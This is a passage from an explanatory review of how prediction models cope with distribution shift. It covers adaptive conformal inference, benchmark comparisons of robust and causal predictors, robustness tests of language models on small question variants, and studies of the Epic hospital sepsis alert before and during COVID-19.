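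Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. They also prove that the agent's own plans never trigger a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. However, no computer can run the agent exactly, and the random handovers to mentors become rare only slowly. If each reward counts 1% less for every step of delay, their schedule leaves mentors in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and 26% after a billion.

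*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor. The agent can only abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can become arbitrarily negative far from familiar inputs, and abstaining reveals nothing about that reward. If the inputs' average distance from familiar ones is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is very far away, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero. Liaw and Plaut's cautious algorithm guarantees this when all inputs come from one fixed distribution, so the shift has to be over before the agent starts to learn.

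### Adaptive conformal inference

Other systems make a prediction and find out afterwards whether it was right. Conformal prediction gives each forecast a range that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The range can be set just wide enough to contain about 90% of the outcomes in held-out data, but a shift can make it too narrow, as in the robot-arm experiment.

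Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after every outcome. Let α be the acceptable share of misses, and let α_t be the share that the method uses to set the range in round t. The update is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers α_t and widens the next range, while a hit raises α_t slightly and narrows it. The step size γ controls how fast this happens. If α_t falls below zero, the range includes every possible value, and if it rises above 1, the range is empty.

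The average share of misses approaches α under any shift at all. To see why, note that α_t can never fall below −γ. Once it is below zero, the range includes everything, so the next round can't be a miss and α_t rises again. No single step is as large as γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds, starting from α₁ = α, gives

α_(T+1) = α + γ × (αT − number of misses).

Since the left side is at least −γ,

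number of misses ≤ αT + (α + γ)/γ.

For α = 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the last term is 21. The number of misses therefore never exceeds 10% of the number of rounds by more than 21, however many shifts occur. A similar argument shows that α_t can't rise above 1 + γ, which stops the share of misses from staying too low. The proof doesn't use probability, so it holds even if an adversary chooses every outcome.

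This is compatible with the impossibility proof in the first section, because the method receives the true outcomes and can fall back on a range that includes every possible outcome.

### A sudden shift, day by day

Suppose a hospital forecasts its emergency admissions every day. Its past errors were spread evenly between 0 and 20 patients, so the range is the forecast plus or minus 20 × (1 − α_t). The hospital accepts a 10% miss rate and uses γ = 0.01. Then an epidemic begins, and every forecast is 19 patients too low. For simplicity, the hospital keeps setting its ranges from the old errors.

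| Day of the epidemic | α_t | Range around the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±18.00 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.091 | ±18.18 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.082 | ±18.36 | Miss |
| 4 | 0.073 | ±18.54 | Miss |
| 5 | 0.064 | ±18.72 | Miss |
| 6 | 0.055 | ±18.90 | Miss |
| 7 | 0.046 | ±19.08 | Hit |
| 11 | 0.050 | ±19.00 | Hit |
| 12 | 0.051 | ±18.98 | Miss |

After day 12, the method misses once every ten days. The share of misses since the epidemic began is 60% after ten days, 15% after 100 days and 10.5% after 1,000 days. A fixed range of ±18 would miss every day. With γ = 0.05, the first run of misses would last two days instead of six, but in ordinary times each miss would change the range five times as much.

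If the forecasts were 25 patients too low, no range based on the old errors would be wide enough. The method would miss for 12 days. After that, the range would include every possible number for nine days, miss on the tenth, and repeat. The long-run share of misses would be the guaranteed 10%, but the hospital would learn nothing from the ranges. Gibbs and Candès reduce this problem in their experiments by recalculating the forecasts and errors from recent data.

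The guarantee can hold even when the ranges are useless. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a method could meet it on any data by alternating, in the right proportions, between ranges that contain every possible value and ranges that contain none.

### Guarantees over shorter periods

A correct long-run average can also hide long periods of poor performance. Gibbs and Candès predicted ranges for the volatility of stock prices and measured coverage, the share of ranges that contained the outcome, over two-year windows. When they based the ranges on errors relative to the forecast, coverage stayed close to 90%. When they used absolute errors, coverage varied widely, although the same long-run guarantee applied.

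Later methods are designed to recover faster. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) lets the step size shrink while conditions seem stable and raises it again after a suspected shift. The long-run guarantee still holds if these resets are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too quickly. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) chooses the step size automatically and bounds the coverage error over shorter periods, with a bound that grows with how fast the best setting changes.

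Bhatnagar and colleagues start a new learner in every round, give each a limited lifetime and combine them according to their performance. A learner's steps shrink as it ages, so one that starts after a shift adapts faster than an old one. Over any stretch of k rounds, the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed width by an amount that grows roughly as √k, so the excess per round shrinks as the stretch gets longer. The loss penalizes both misses and unnecessary width, but a low loss over a stretch does not by itself guarantee the right share of misses there.

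No method can give such a guarantee for each round, as Chencheng Fang (2026) proves in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*. The method has to issue its range before the outcome is known, so if the range is finite, a shift in that round can move the outcome outside it with a probability close to 1. The guarantee can hold only if the range includes every possible outcome.

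Fang instead limits the average probability of a miss since the start. With 95% confidence, this average never exceeds the target, whatever the shift. The first ranges have to include everything, because if the first finite range comes in round t and is certain to miss, the average is already 1/t. With a target of 5%, no range can be finite before round 20. Fang's algorithm waits about 80 to 310 rounds, depending on how it allows for chance, so a hospital with daily forecasts could go without a usable range for most of a year.

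In 500 simulated runs with two sudden shifts, Fang's method stayed below the target in every run, while the original adaptive method exceeded it at some point in almost every run. But a guarantee for a fixed recent period, such as the last 500 rounds, cannot stay informative forever. To keep such a guarantee, Fang's method eventually issues finite ranges in at most 5% of rounds, so Fang recommends periods that grow faster than √t.

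A guarantee for the next prediction is possible if someone limits the shift beforehand. The method in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) needs no outcomes after deployment, but the user still has to specify the size of the shift with two numbers: how far every case may move, and what share of cases may move anywhere.

### What the help has to deliver

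A mentor has to answer before the agent acts. This works when a surgeon supervises a robot, but not when a car must brake within half a second, unless the car can stop safely and then wait for an answer. Like refusals, questions can arrive in bursts that overwhelm the people who answer them.

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need the true outcome until after the action, but then it needs it promptly. Gibbs and Candès assume that each outcome arrives before the next prediction, and leave delays as an open problem. If the hospital's admission counts arrived 30 days late and it applied each update when the count came in, its range would miss the true count on the first 36 days instead of the first six. Reports of those misses would keep arriving after the range was wide enough, and would push α_t so far below zero that the range included every possible number for about eight months. The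 delay can be longer in cancer screening, where a missed tumour may not be found for years.

The more basic problem is that the method learns from its own misses. Six bad forecasts of admissions may mean six days of overtime. But if a car uses the range to predict where a pedestrian will be, the first miss can kill someone, and later accurate predictions do not compensate for that, even if the overall share of misses is exactly on target.

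Choosing a very small α does not solve this. As with calibrated uncertainty sets, very low failure rates require a lot of data, and a finite range for a target of one miss in a million needs about a million past errors. The bound also always allows at least one miss, because (α + γ)/γ is greater than 1 for any positive α and γ.

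## Controlled comparisons on real and simulated data

The proofs put an upper limit on the loss, but they don't show how often an ordinary model would have done just as well. Researchers measure this by training ordinary and robust models on the same data and testing both after a shift. Ordinary models have done well in most of these comparisons, even against causal predictors.

### Average and worst-case error

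A stable predictor can have a higher average error than an unstable one even when the modeller knows the causal graph. Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated an outcome Y that affects a feature X with a strength that varies between environments. The strength was 5 in training. For deployment, they drew 1,000 strengths from a normal distribution centred on 5, and repeated this for many standard deviations σ. They compared an unstable predictor, which uses X directly, with a stable one whose error is the same at every strength.

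The unstable predictor did better on average when σ was below 3.1, about two thirds of the values tested. However, its highest error across the draws was higher than the stable predictor's at every σ. A compromise that added unstable features whenever they lowered the average error had the same poor worst case for σ below 3.3.

A simpler version shows how this happens. Let X = λY + e, where Y and e are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If λ is 5 in training, the best linear prediction of Y is 5X/26. A stable predictor has to ignore X, so its mean squared error is 1 for every λ.

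| Strength λ in use | Error using X | Error ignoring X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.04 | 1 |
| −5 | 3.88 | 1 |

If λ varies around 5 with standard deviation σ, the average error using X is 1/26 + 25σ²/676, which stays below 1 until σ reaches 5.1. At σ = 3 the average is 0.37, but a λ three standard deviations from 5 gives an error of about 3. The chance that 1,000 draws include one at least that extreme is 93%.

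Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals. They trained models on each season in turn to predict rentals from the weather, then tested them on the other three seasons. The unstable model used all four weather measurements, while the stable model used only humidity and wind speed, which an algorithm had picked because their relation to rentals was stable.

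| Squared error | All four measurements | Humidity and wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training season, median | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons, average | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons, highest minus lowest | 105 | 35 |

Using the stable measurements therefore raised the error by about 11% in the training season and 14% in the others, but made the range of errors a third as wide. That could be worthwhile if very large errors do disproportionate harm. But the algorithm used data from all four seasons to pick those measurements, and someone preparing for an unfamiliar season would not have data from that season.

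### Robust optimization on census and traffic data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 22 methods, including several forms of DRO, on five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained models on data from one place, period or age group and tested them on data from another, using over 86,000 configurations. The methods' ranking changed from shift to shift, and DRO's results varied considerably with its settings.

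They also estimated how much of each drop in accuracy came from Y|X shift, by comparing models on the kinds of input that occur in both the training and target distributions. The table gives the drop for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The last column shows the share of variation in target accuracy, across all methods and settings, that accuracy on the training distribution could explain.

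| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y given X | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
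| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

The researchers constructed the last shift artificially to get a strong covariate shift. Among 169 natural pairs with a performance drop of more than 8 points, Y|X shift accounted for most of the drop in 87% of them. When Y|X shift dominates, good performance on the training distribution does not reliably indicate which model will do well on the target.

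Liu and colleagues extended the study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2025) to eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Y|X shifts were still the most common, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Although the radius of the uncertainty set is central to DRO theory, the radius and the choice of set had less effect than the model's tuning and type, for instance whether it used decision trees.

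Robust methods can do little about Y|X shift. Suppose 80% of people with a certain education and job have high incomes in California, but only 60% of such people do in the target. The best prediction for them is "yes" in both places, so accuracy falls by 20 points and no method can prevent it. If the share instead falls from 60% to 40%, the best prediction changes to "no". A model that must protect against both a 60% and a 40% share can at best guess at random. Compared with predicting "yes", this lowers accuracy by 10 points in California and raises it by 10 in the target.

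Better data can help more. When Liu and colleagues added English-speaking ability to the income model, its accuracy drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, with no loss in California. They also found that a small set of labelled validation data from the target helped a great deal. Both remedies require some knowledge of the target, if only which feature to record.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 types of model on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as health, finance and education. No method designed for robustness consistently beat ordinary training. Accuracy in the training domain had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy in the new domain. Training-domain accuracy and the change in how common each outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in new-domain accuracy.

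This can be consistent with the weak relationships in the table above, though the two seem to conflict. A correlation across tasks can arise because some tasks are easier than others both with and without the shift, whereas Liu and colleagues compared models on a single task and shift. Someone choosing a model for one hospital needs the within-task comparison.

DRO's poor results might be due to researchers setting its radius badly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that many robust methods rely on heuristic or even arbitrary choices. It proposes ordering the training cases in each group by similarity, holding out the fifth at either end, and choosing the radius that works best on the held-out cases from minority groups. This imitates a shift, but only towards cases that already exist in the training data.

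### Causal features against all features

The causal methods have the strongest guarantees for large shifts, so their results in practice are especially interesting. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) trained 42,000 models on 16 tasks, most of them from TableShift. For each task, they used published research to classify the features. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. They called it arguably causal if it plausibly affects the outcome or if the effect could run both ways.

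One task was to predict who has diabetes, with the training and target domains defined by race. Of 25 features, four were causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Another 13, such as obesity and diet, were arguably causal. Six, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one, up to statistical error. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. Models that used every feature also had a significantly smaller drop in accuracy in seven tasks. Models restricted to causal features had the smaller drop only in hospital mortality, because the model always predicted the most common outcome.

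In all five tasks with features that were effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Algorithms for discovering causes from data rarely found any. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives average accuracies for eight of these datasets. Besides XGBoost and an ordinary neural network, it tests Group DRO, which minimizes the highest loss among known groups, and two methods inspired by causality. IRM searches for features that support the same classifier in every training environment, and VREx penalizes differences in loss between those environments.

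| Method | Training domain, all features | New domain, all features | New domain, arguably causal | New domain, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 69.9% |
| Neural network | 83.6% | 73.3% | 73.8% | 69.7% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 69.6% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% | 63.0% | 61.2% |
| VREx | 59.7% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 56.6% |

These results are averages over five random settings without tuning, which may especially disadvantage IRM and VREx. Still, they show why a small drop in accuracy means little by itself. With all features, Group DRO lost 6.1 points in the new domain and the neural network lost 10.4, but Group DRO was less accurate than the neural network in both domains. VREx was more accurate in the new domain than in the training domain, but it was the least accurate of the five methods in both.

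The table also complicates the case for using every feature, because most of the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal ones. Adding the remaining features raised XGBoost's accuracy in the new domain by only 0.3 points and lowered the accuracy of three other methods. Much of the apparent advantage of non-causal features may therefore come from causes that the stricter selection left out.

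### Why the experiments and the proofs disagree

The causal guarantees cover shifts of any size in the inputs, but the shifts in these benchmarks may be too moderate for that protection to matter. In the anchor regression example, ordinary regression did better until the mean square of the anchor reached four times its training value. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features had the best accuracy only under strong shifts. They conclude that their results are consistent with the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs.

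The moderate size of the shift cannot be the whole explanation. If only the inputs shift and the causal features are complete, causal predictors should catch up as the shift grows, but they fell further behind. With XGBoost, using only causal features lowered performance by 4.0 points in the training domain and 7.1 in the new one. The other four methods in the table also did relatively worse with causal features after the shift.

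Some of this could be an artefact of measuring accuracy. Suppose a model always answers "no", and the share of people for whom "yes" is correct rises from 20% to 35%. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, even though its answer never changes. Nastl and Hardt report that their findings also hold for balanced accuracy, which gives the "yes" and "no" cases equal weight, so a constant answer always scores 50%. This supports their conclusion that causal features predict less well, but a predictor can do badly because it uses too little information rather than because it is unstable.

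Another reply is that average accuracy is not worst-case loss. Each task has a single new domain, so the score is an average over the people in that domain and doesn't measure how a model would do in the worst domain it might meet. Even if the 16 tasks were a random sample of deployments, 16 successes in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with ordinary models failing badly in up to 17% of deployments. In the break-even calculation, a 17% failure rate justifies protection if a failure costs more than about six times as much as the protection does. This reply is correct, but it shows only that causal predictors could be better in the worst case and gives no evidence that they are.

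Nastl and Hardt may also have misidentified some causes. In two tasks based on intensive-care records, they classed only five of 7,491 features as causal. To check how much such mistakes mattered, they added and removed single features and tested 500 random sets of features per task. The only exceptions to their result came from the task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain. Since that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, these exceptions don't support using causal predictors.

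These checks are reassuring about single errors, but less so about the whole selection. Twenty-five features have 33 million possible subsets, so a random sample of 500 could easily miss a good one. No subset can include a cause that nobody recorded. Unrecorded causes are a better defense of the theorem than of the method, because a hospital that wants to use a causal predictor will usually have incomplete records too.

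Stable predictors also do not have to rely on causes of the outcome. In the aspirin example, neither feature causes cancer, so selecting only causal features would leave nothing to predict with, but graph surgery uses both. The 16 tasks did not test methods like graph surgery, which need a causal graph and someone to specify which mechanism they expect to change.

A better test might use the pneumonia records that Subbaswamy and colleagues and Nastl and Hardt mention. A model trained on hospital patients learned that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to admit would be dangerous, since those patients have not yet received that care. In this case, researchers can name the unstable mechanism in advance, and the ordinary model fails on a group that is easy to overlook when looking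 only at average accuracy.

A few labelled cases from the target can help decide between causal and ordinary predictors. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, prove for linear regression that the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in target error between the candidate predictors. Ignoring constants, it takes about 250 labelled patients to tell apart two predictors whose squared errors differ by 0.004, like the two in the aspirin example under the swapped policy. Δ tends to grow with the size of the shift, so causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts.

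### The confounding explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ordinary training to hidden confounding. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome. If it becomes more or less common in a new domain, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome changes, so a predictor based on those causes becomes unstable. Other features may improve the prediction because they contain information about the confounder, even if they do not affect the outcome.

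In the anchor regression example, the causal predictor also did worse than ordinary regression when the hidden variable shifted, and using a noisy recording of that variable removed the problem. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, adding features that the hidden confounder affects also reduced the error after a shift.

Their theory expresses the information that a prediction Ŷ contains about the outcome Y as

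I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ).

Here φ(X) is the set of features the model extracts from the inputs, E is the environment, and I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The first term on the right is the information the features give about the outcome within each environment, and the second is the information the prediction fails to use. The formula has no term that favors features for being the same across environments. The formula holds when a confounder affects both inputs and outcome, and when the inputs either all cause the outcome or all result from it.

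The evidence that real data fit this theory is weaker. To measure Y|X shift, Reddy and colleagues estimate I(Y; E | X), which is how much the environment reveals about the outcome once the inputs are known. For a yes-or-no outcome this cannot exceed 1 bit, or 0.69 in natural units, but their estimates for seven of the eight datasets lie between 1.88 and 2.13. The quantity must also satisfy

I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E).

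Putting their estimates into the right-hand side gives values between 0.02 and 0.42. The relation between inputs and outcome therefore probably changes, but much less than their direct estimates suggest.

Such a change can also come from the outcome's own mechanism rather than from a confounder. For example, US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so two households with the same income may get different results in different states. The researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest confounders for several datasets, which produces plausible candidates but does not show that they shifted.

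Even if hidden confounding is common, it only partly settles the dispute. It explains why a theorem that assumes stable causes does not apply to these benchmarks. But a feature that stands in for a confounder helps only while its relation to the confounder lasts, and in the aspirin example a new prescribing policy reversed that relation. Using all the features therefore relies on the next shift mostly preserving such relations, as the recorded shifts seem to have done.

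There is also some evidence in favour of causal methods. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features, without discarding everything that isn't a cause. Under artificial shifts, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. Those shifts left the causal mechanisms intact by design, which favoured the method. On census data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. This suggests that causal knowledge may be more useful for guiding feature construction than for strictly filtering features.

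### General-purpose models and small changes

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that learn from many tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. On three TableShift tasks, AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the type of shift.

Models trained on real tables did better than those trained on artificial ones, but they lost about as much under shift. Some of the differences could be noise. The credit task had only 278 test cases from the training domain, so an AUC near 0.72 has a standard error of at least about 0.03. These results, like those from TableShift, suggest that a better ordinary model is also better after a moderate shift, but they do not show that it is more robust.

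Researchers can test much smaller changes with language models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names, reordered clauses or a new image layout. They gave each question six times to each of 18 models and calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

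| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

About half of this gap came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others, which can happen even when the questions don't change. The original questions and their variants were also about equally difficult on average, so switching from one to the other would barely affect a model's overall score.

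The average hides some large differences, however. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant. All 18 models together failed it on 78 of 108 tries (72%), compared with 11 of 324 (3%) on the other three variants. If that variant became much more common in use, the error rate would rise sharply although the task had hardly changed. Goldwasser and colleagues described this problem, in which a target distribution concentrates on a known mistake.

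Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates do not apply to easy questions in general. The results also cover only small shifts, such as a slight change in layout. Failure shows that a model is not robust to even some small shifts, but a model that passes every variant may still fail on an unfamiliar kind of task.

### Shifts that nobody has recorded

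To build a benchmark, researchers need data and outcomes from both sides of a shift, usually with the same features recorded in the same way. This excludes hospitals that replace their records systems, diseases that have no reliable test yet, and every shift that has not happened. Scans from the future machine in the impossibility proof cannot appear in any test set, so adding more benchmark tasks cannot show how a model will handle them.

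Testing more methods does not solve this problem and may add another, because researchers who try 90,000 configurations and keep the best are selecting for the shifts in their collection. A method designed for rare, extreme shifts will look wasteful if the collection contains none, just as fire insurance looks wasteful in a sample of houses that did not burn down. But researchers have no grounds to assume the method would work either, since the collection doesn't test it on such shifts.

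Simulations can include shifts of any size, as in the stock-ordering experiments by Li and colleagues, but their designers must choose what shifts and what stays fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues could make the link between Y and X as strong as they liked because they wrote the equations. The stable predictor's guarantee held because every other equation stayed the same, which is the assumption most in doubt in a real deployment.

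Benchmarks also use stored records, in which the model's predictions never affected anyone. A sepsis model can be accurate on such records and still fail in a hospital if its alerts arrive after doctors have begun treatment.

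## Observational studies of hospital sepsis alerts

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that mortality rises by 4% with each hour that treatment is delayed. A sepsis alert is meant to get patients treated sooner. Software in the hospital's records system calculates a risk score for every patient, often every 15 minutes, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold.

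A patient whose case is missed can lose those hours, but false alarms also do harm. Liu (2026) points out in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* that false alarms lead to unnecessary antibiotics, which encourage resistant bacteria, and that staff who get too many alerts stop responding to them. Overtreatment is already common. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* found resistant bacteria in only 9.5% of the suspected cases that US hospitals treated with broad-spectrum drugs. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative. A hospital that lowers its alert threshold to miss fewer cases may therefore find that staff ignore the alerts.

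### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells records software to more than half of US hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 admissions to their hospital from 2018 and 2019 and measured an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Liu adds that it flagged 18% of all patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. These figures imply that about 65 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, and that the model flagged 180 patients, including 22 of those 65, and missed the other 43.

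Much of the gap may come from how each side defined sepsis, rather than from the model failing in a new hospital. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and colleagues in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when only scores from before treatment were counted.

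Performance was also weak outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines results for 922,754 patients and reports an AUC of 0.65.

### What happened in the spring of 2020

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and 23 other hospitals, including at most one per patient per day.

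| Time relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before | 10,302 | 881 | 9% |
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. This was partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which left them with fewer healthy patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day.

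There are two explanations for those extra alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe them as spurious. They argue that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, while the model still applied the old relation. This would be a Y|X shift. Wong and colleagues (2021) instead note that the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could be pure covariate shift, with each score corresponding to the same risk of sepsis as before. Karandeep Singh of Michigan is an author of both papers, so the explanations do not come from opposing groups.

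Patients were certainly sicker. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found that 5.0% of admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals between March and May 2020 had sepsis due to COVID-19, and a third of those patients died. Another 7.4% of admissions had presumed bacterial sepsis.

More sepsis cannot fully explain the rise in alerts, however. In the pre-pandemic Michigan data, the model flagged a third of patients with sepsis and about 17% of those without it. If the number of sepsis cases had doubled and those two rates had stayed the same, the share of patients flagged would have risen only from 18% to 19%. The comparison is rough because these rates are per admission and the 24-hospital figures are daily, but scores must have risen within at least one of the two groups. They may have risen because patients without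 sepsis were also sicker, or because the model misclassified a viral illness as a bacterial one.

Separating the explanations requires knowing how often an alert at a given score was correct before and during the first wave. The 2021 study did not measure accuracy. A more robust model would have helped only if the alerts had become less accurate. If they were as accurate as before, the hospital's problem was too few staff to answer them.

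It is unclear what counts as a correct alert here, because an alert could accurately identify sepsis and still prompt the wrong treatment. Formal definitions of sepsis do not depend on which germ causes it, so an alert for a patient with organ failure from COVID-19 was right. But hospitals had built their response to the alert around antibiotics, which do not treat viruses. Over the whole period Shappell and colleagues studied, only 3.1% of patients with COVID-19 sepsis had a positive blood culture in their first two days.

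### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. All four, including Michigan, had been using version 1 for alerts until the switch, so Michigan's pause was not permanent.

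To compare the systems, the researchers looked up the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

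Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every health system, but most of its alerts were still false. The required score varied widely between systems, although each had tuned the model on its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The researchers suggest that the model performs worse on sepsis that begins in hospital and on the complicated patients whom large referral centres such as Michigan treat.

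Local routines also matter, as with the differences in aspirin prescribing between hospitals. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If their cases count as missed, the share caught at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%.

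### One model, two very different scores

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. Clinicians did not see the scores. The AUC was 0.86 at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level.

The patient-level analysis uses one score per hospitalization, which is the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The prediction-level analysis checks, for each hour, whether a high score in the past two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight.

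Suppose a patient triggers an alert three hours after arrival and doctors find nothing, but on the third day a second alert is followed by sepsis. Patient-level scoring counts this as one success and leaves out the early false alarm, while prediction-level scoring counts that alarm against the model. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alarm, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis.

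There were 6 false alerts for each true one at the patient level and 24 at the prediction level. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, so an early false alert can suppress a later true one. When the researchers simulated this muting, the AUC fell to 0.53.

Which figure is more relevant depends on the use. A hospital deciding whom to put on a watchlist may care about performance per patient, while a nurse receiving repeated alerts experiences performance per prediction. The 0.62 is also low compared with other prediction-level results, such as the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found for sepsis within 12 hours in their 2026 validation. The difference may come partly from local tuning and partly from the method. Tuttle and colleagues compare patients at the same hour of their stay, so the model's score doesn't benefit from sepsis being more common soon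 after arrival.

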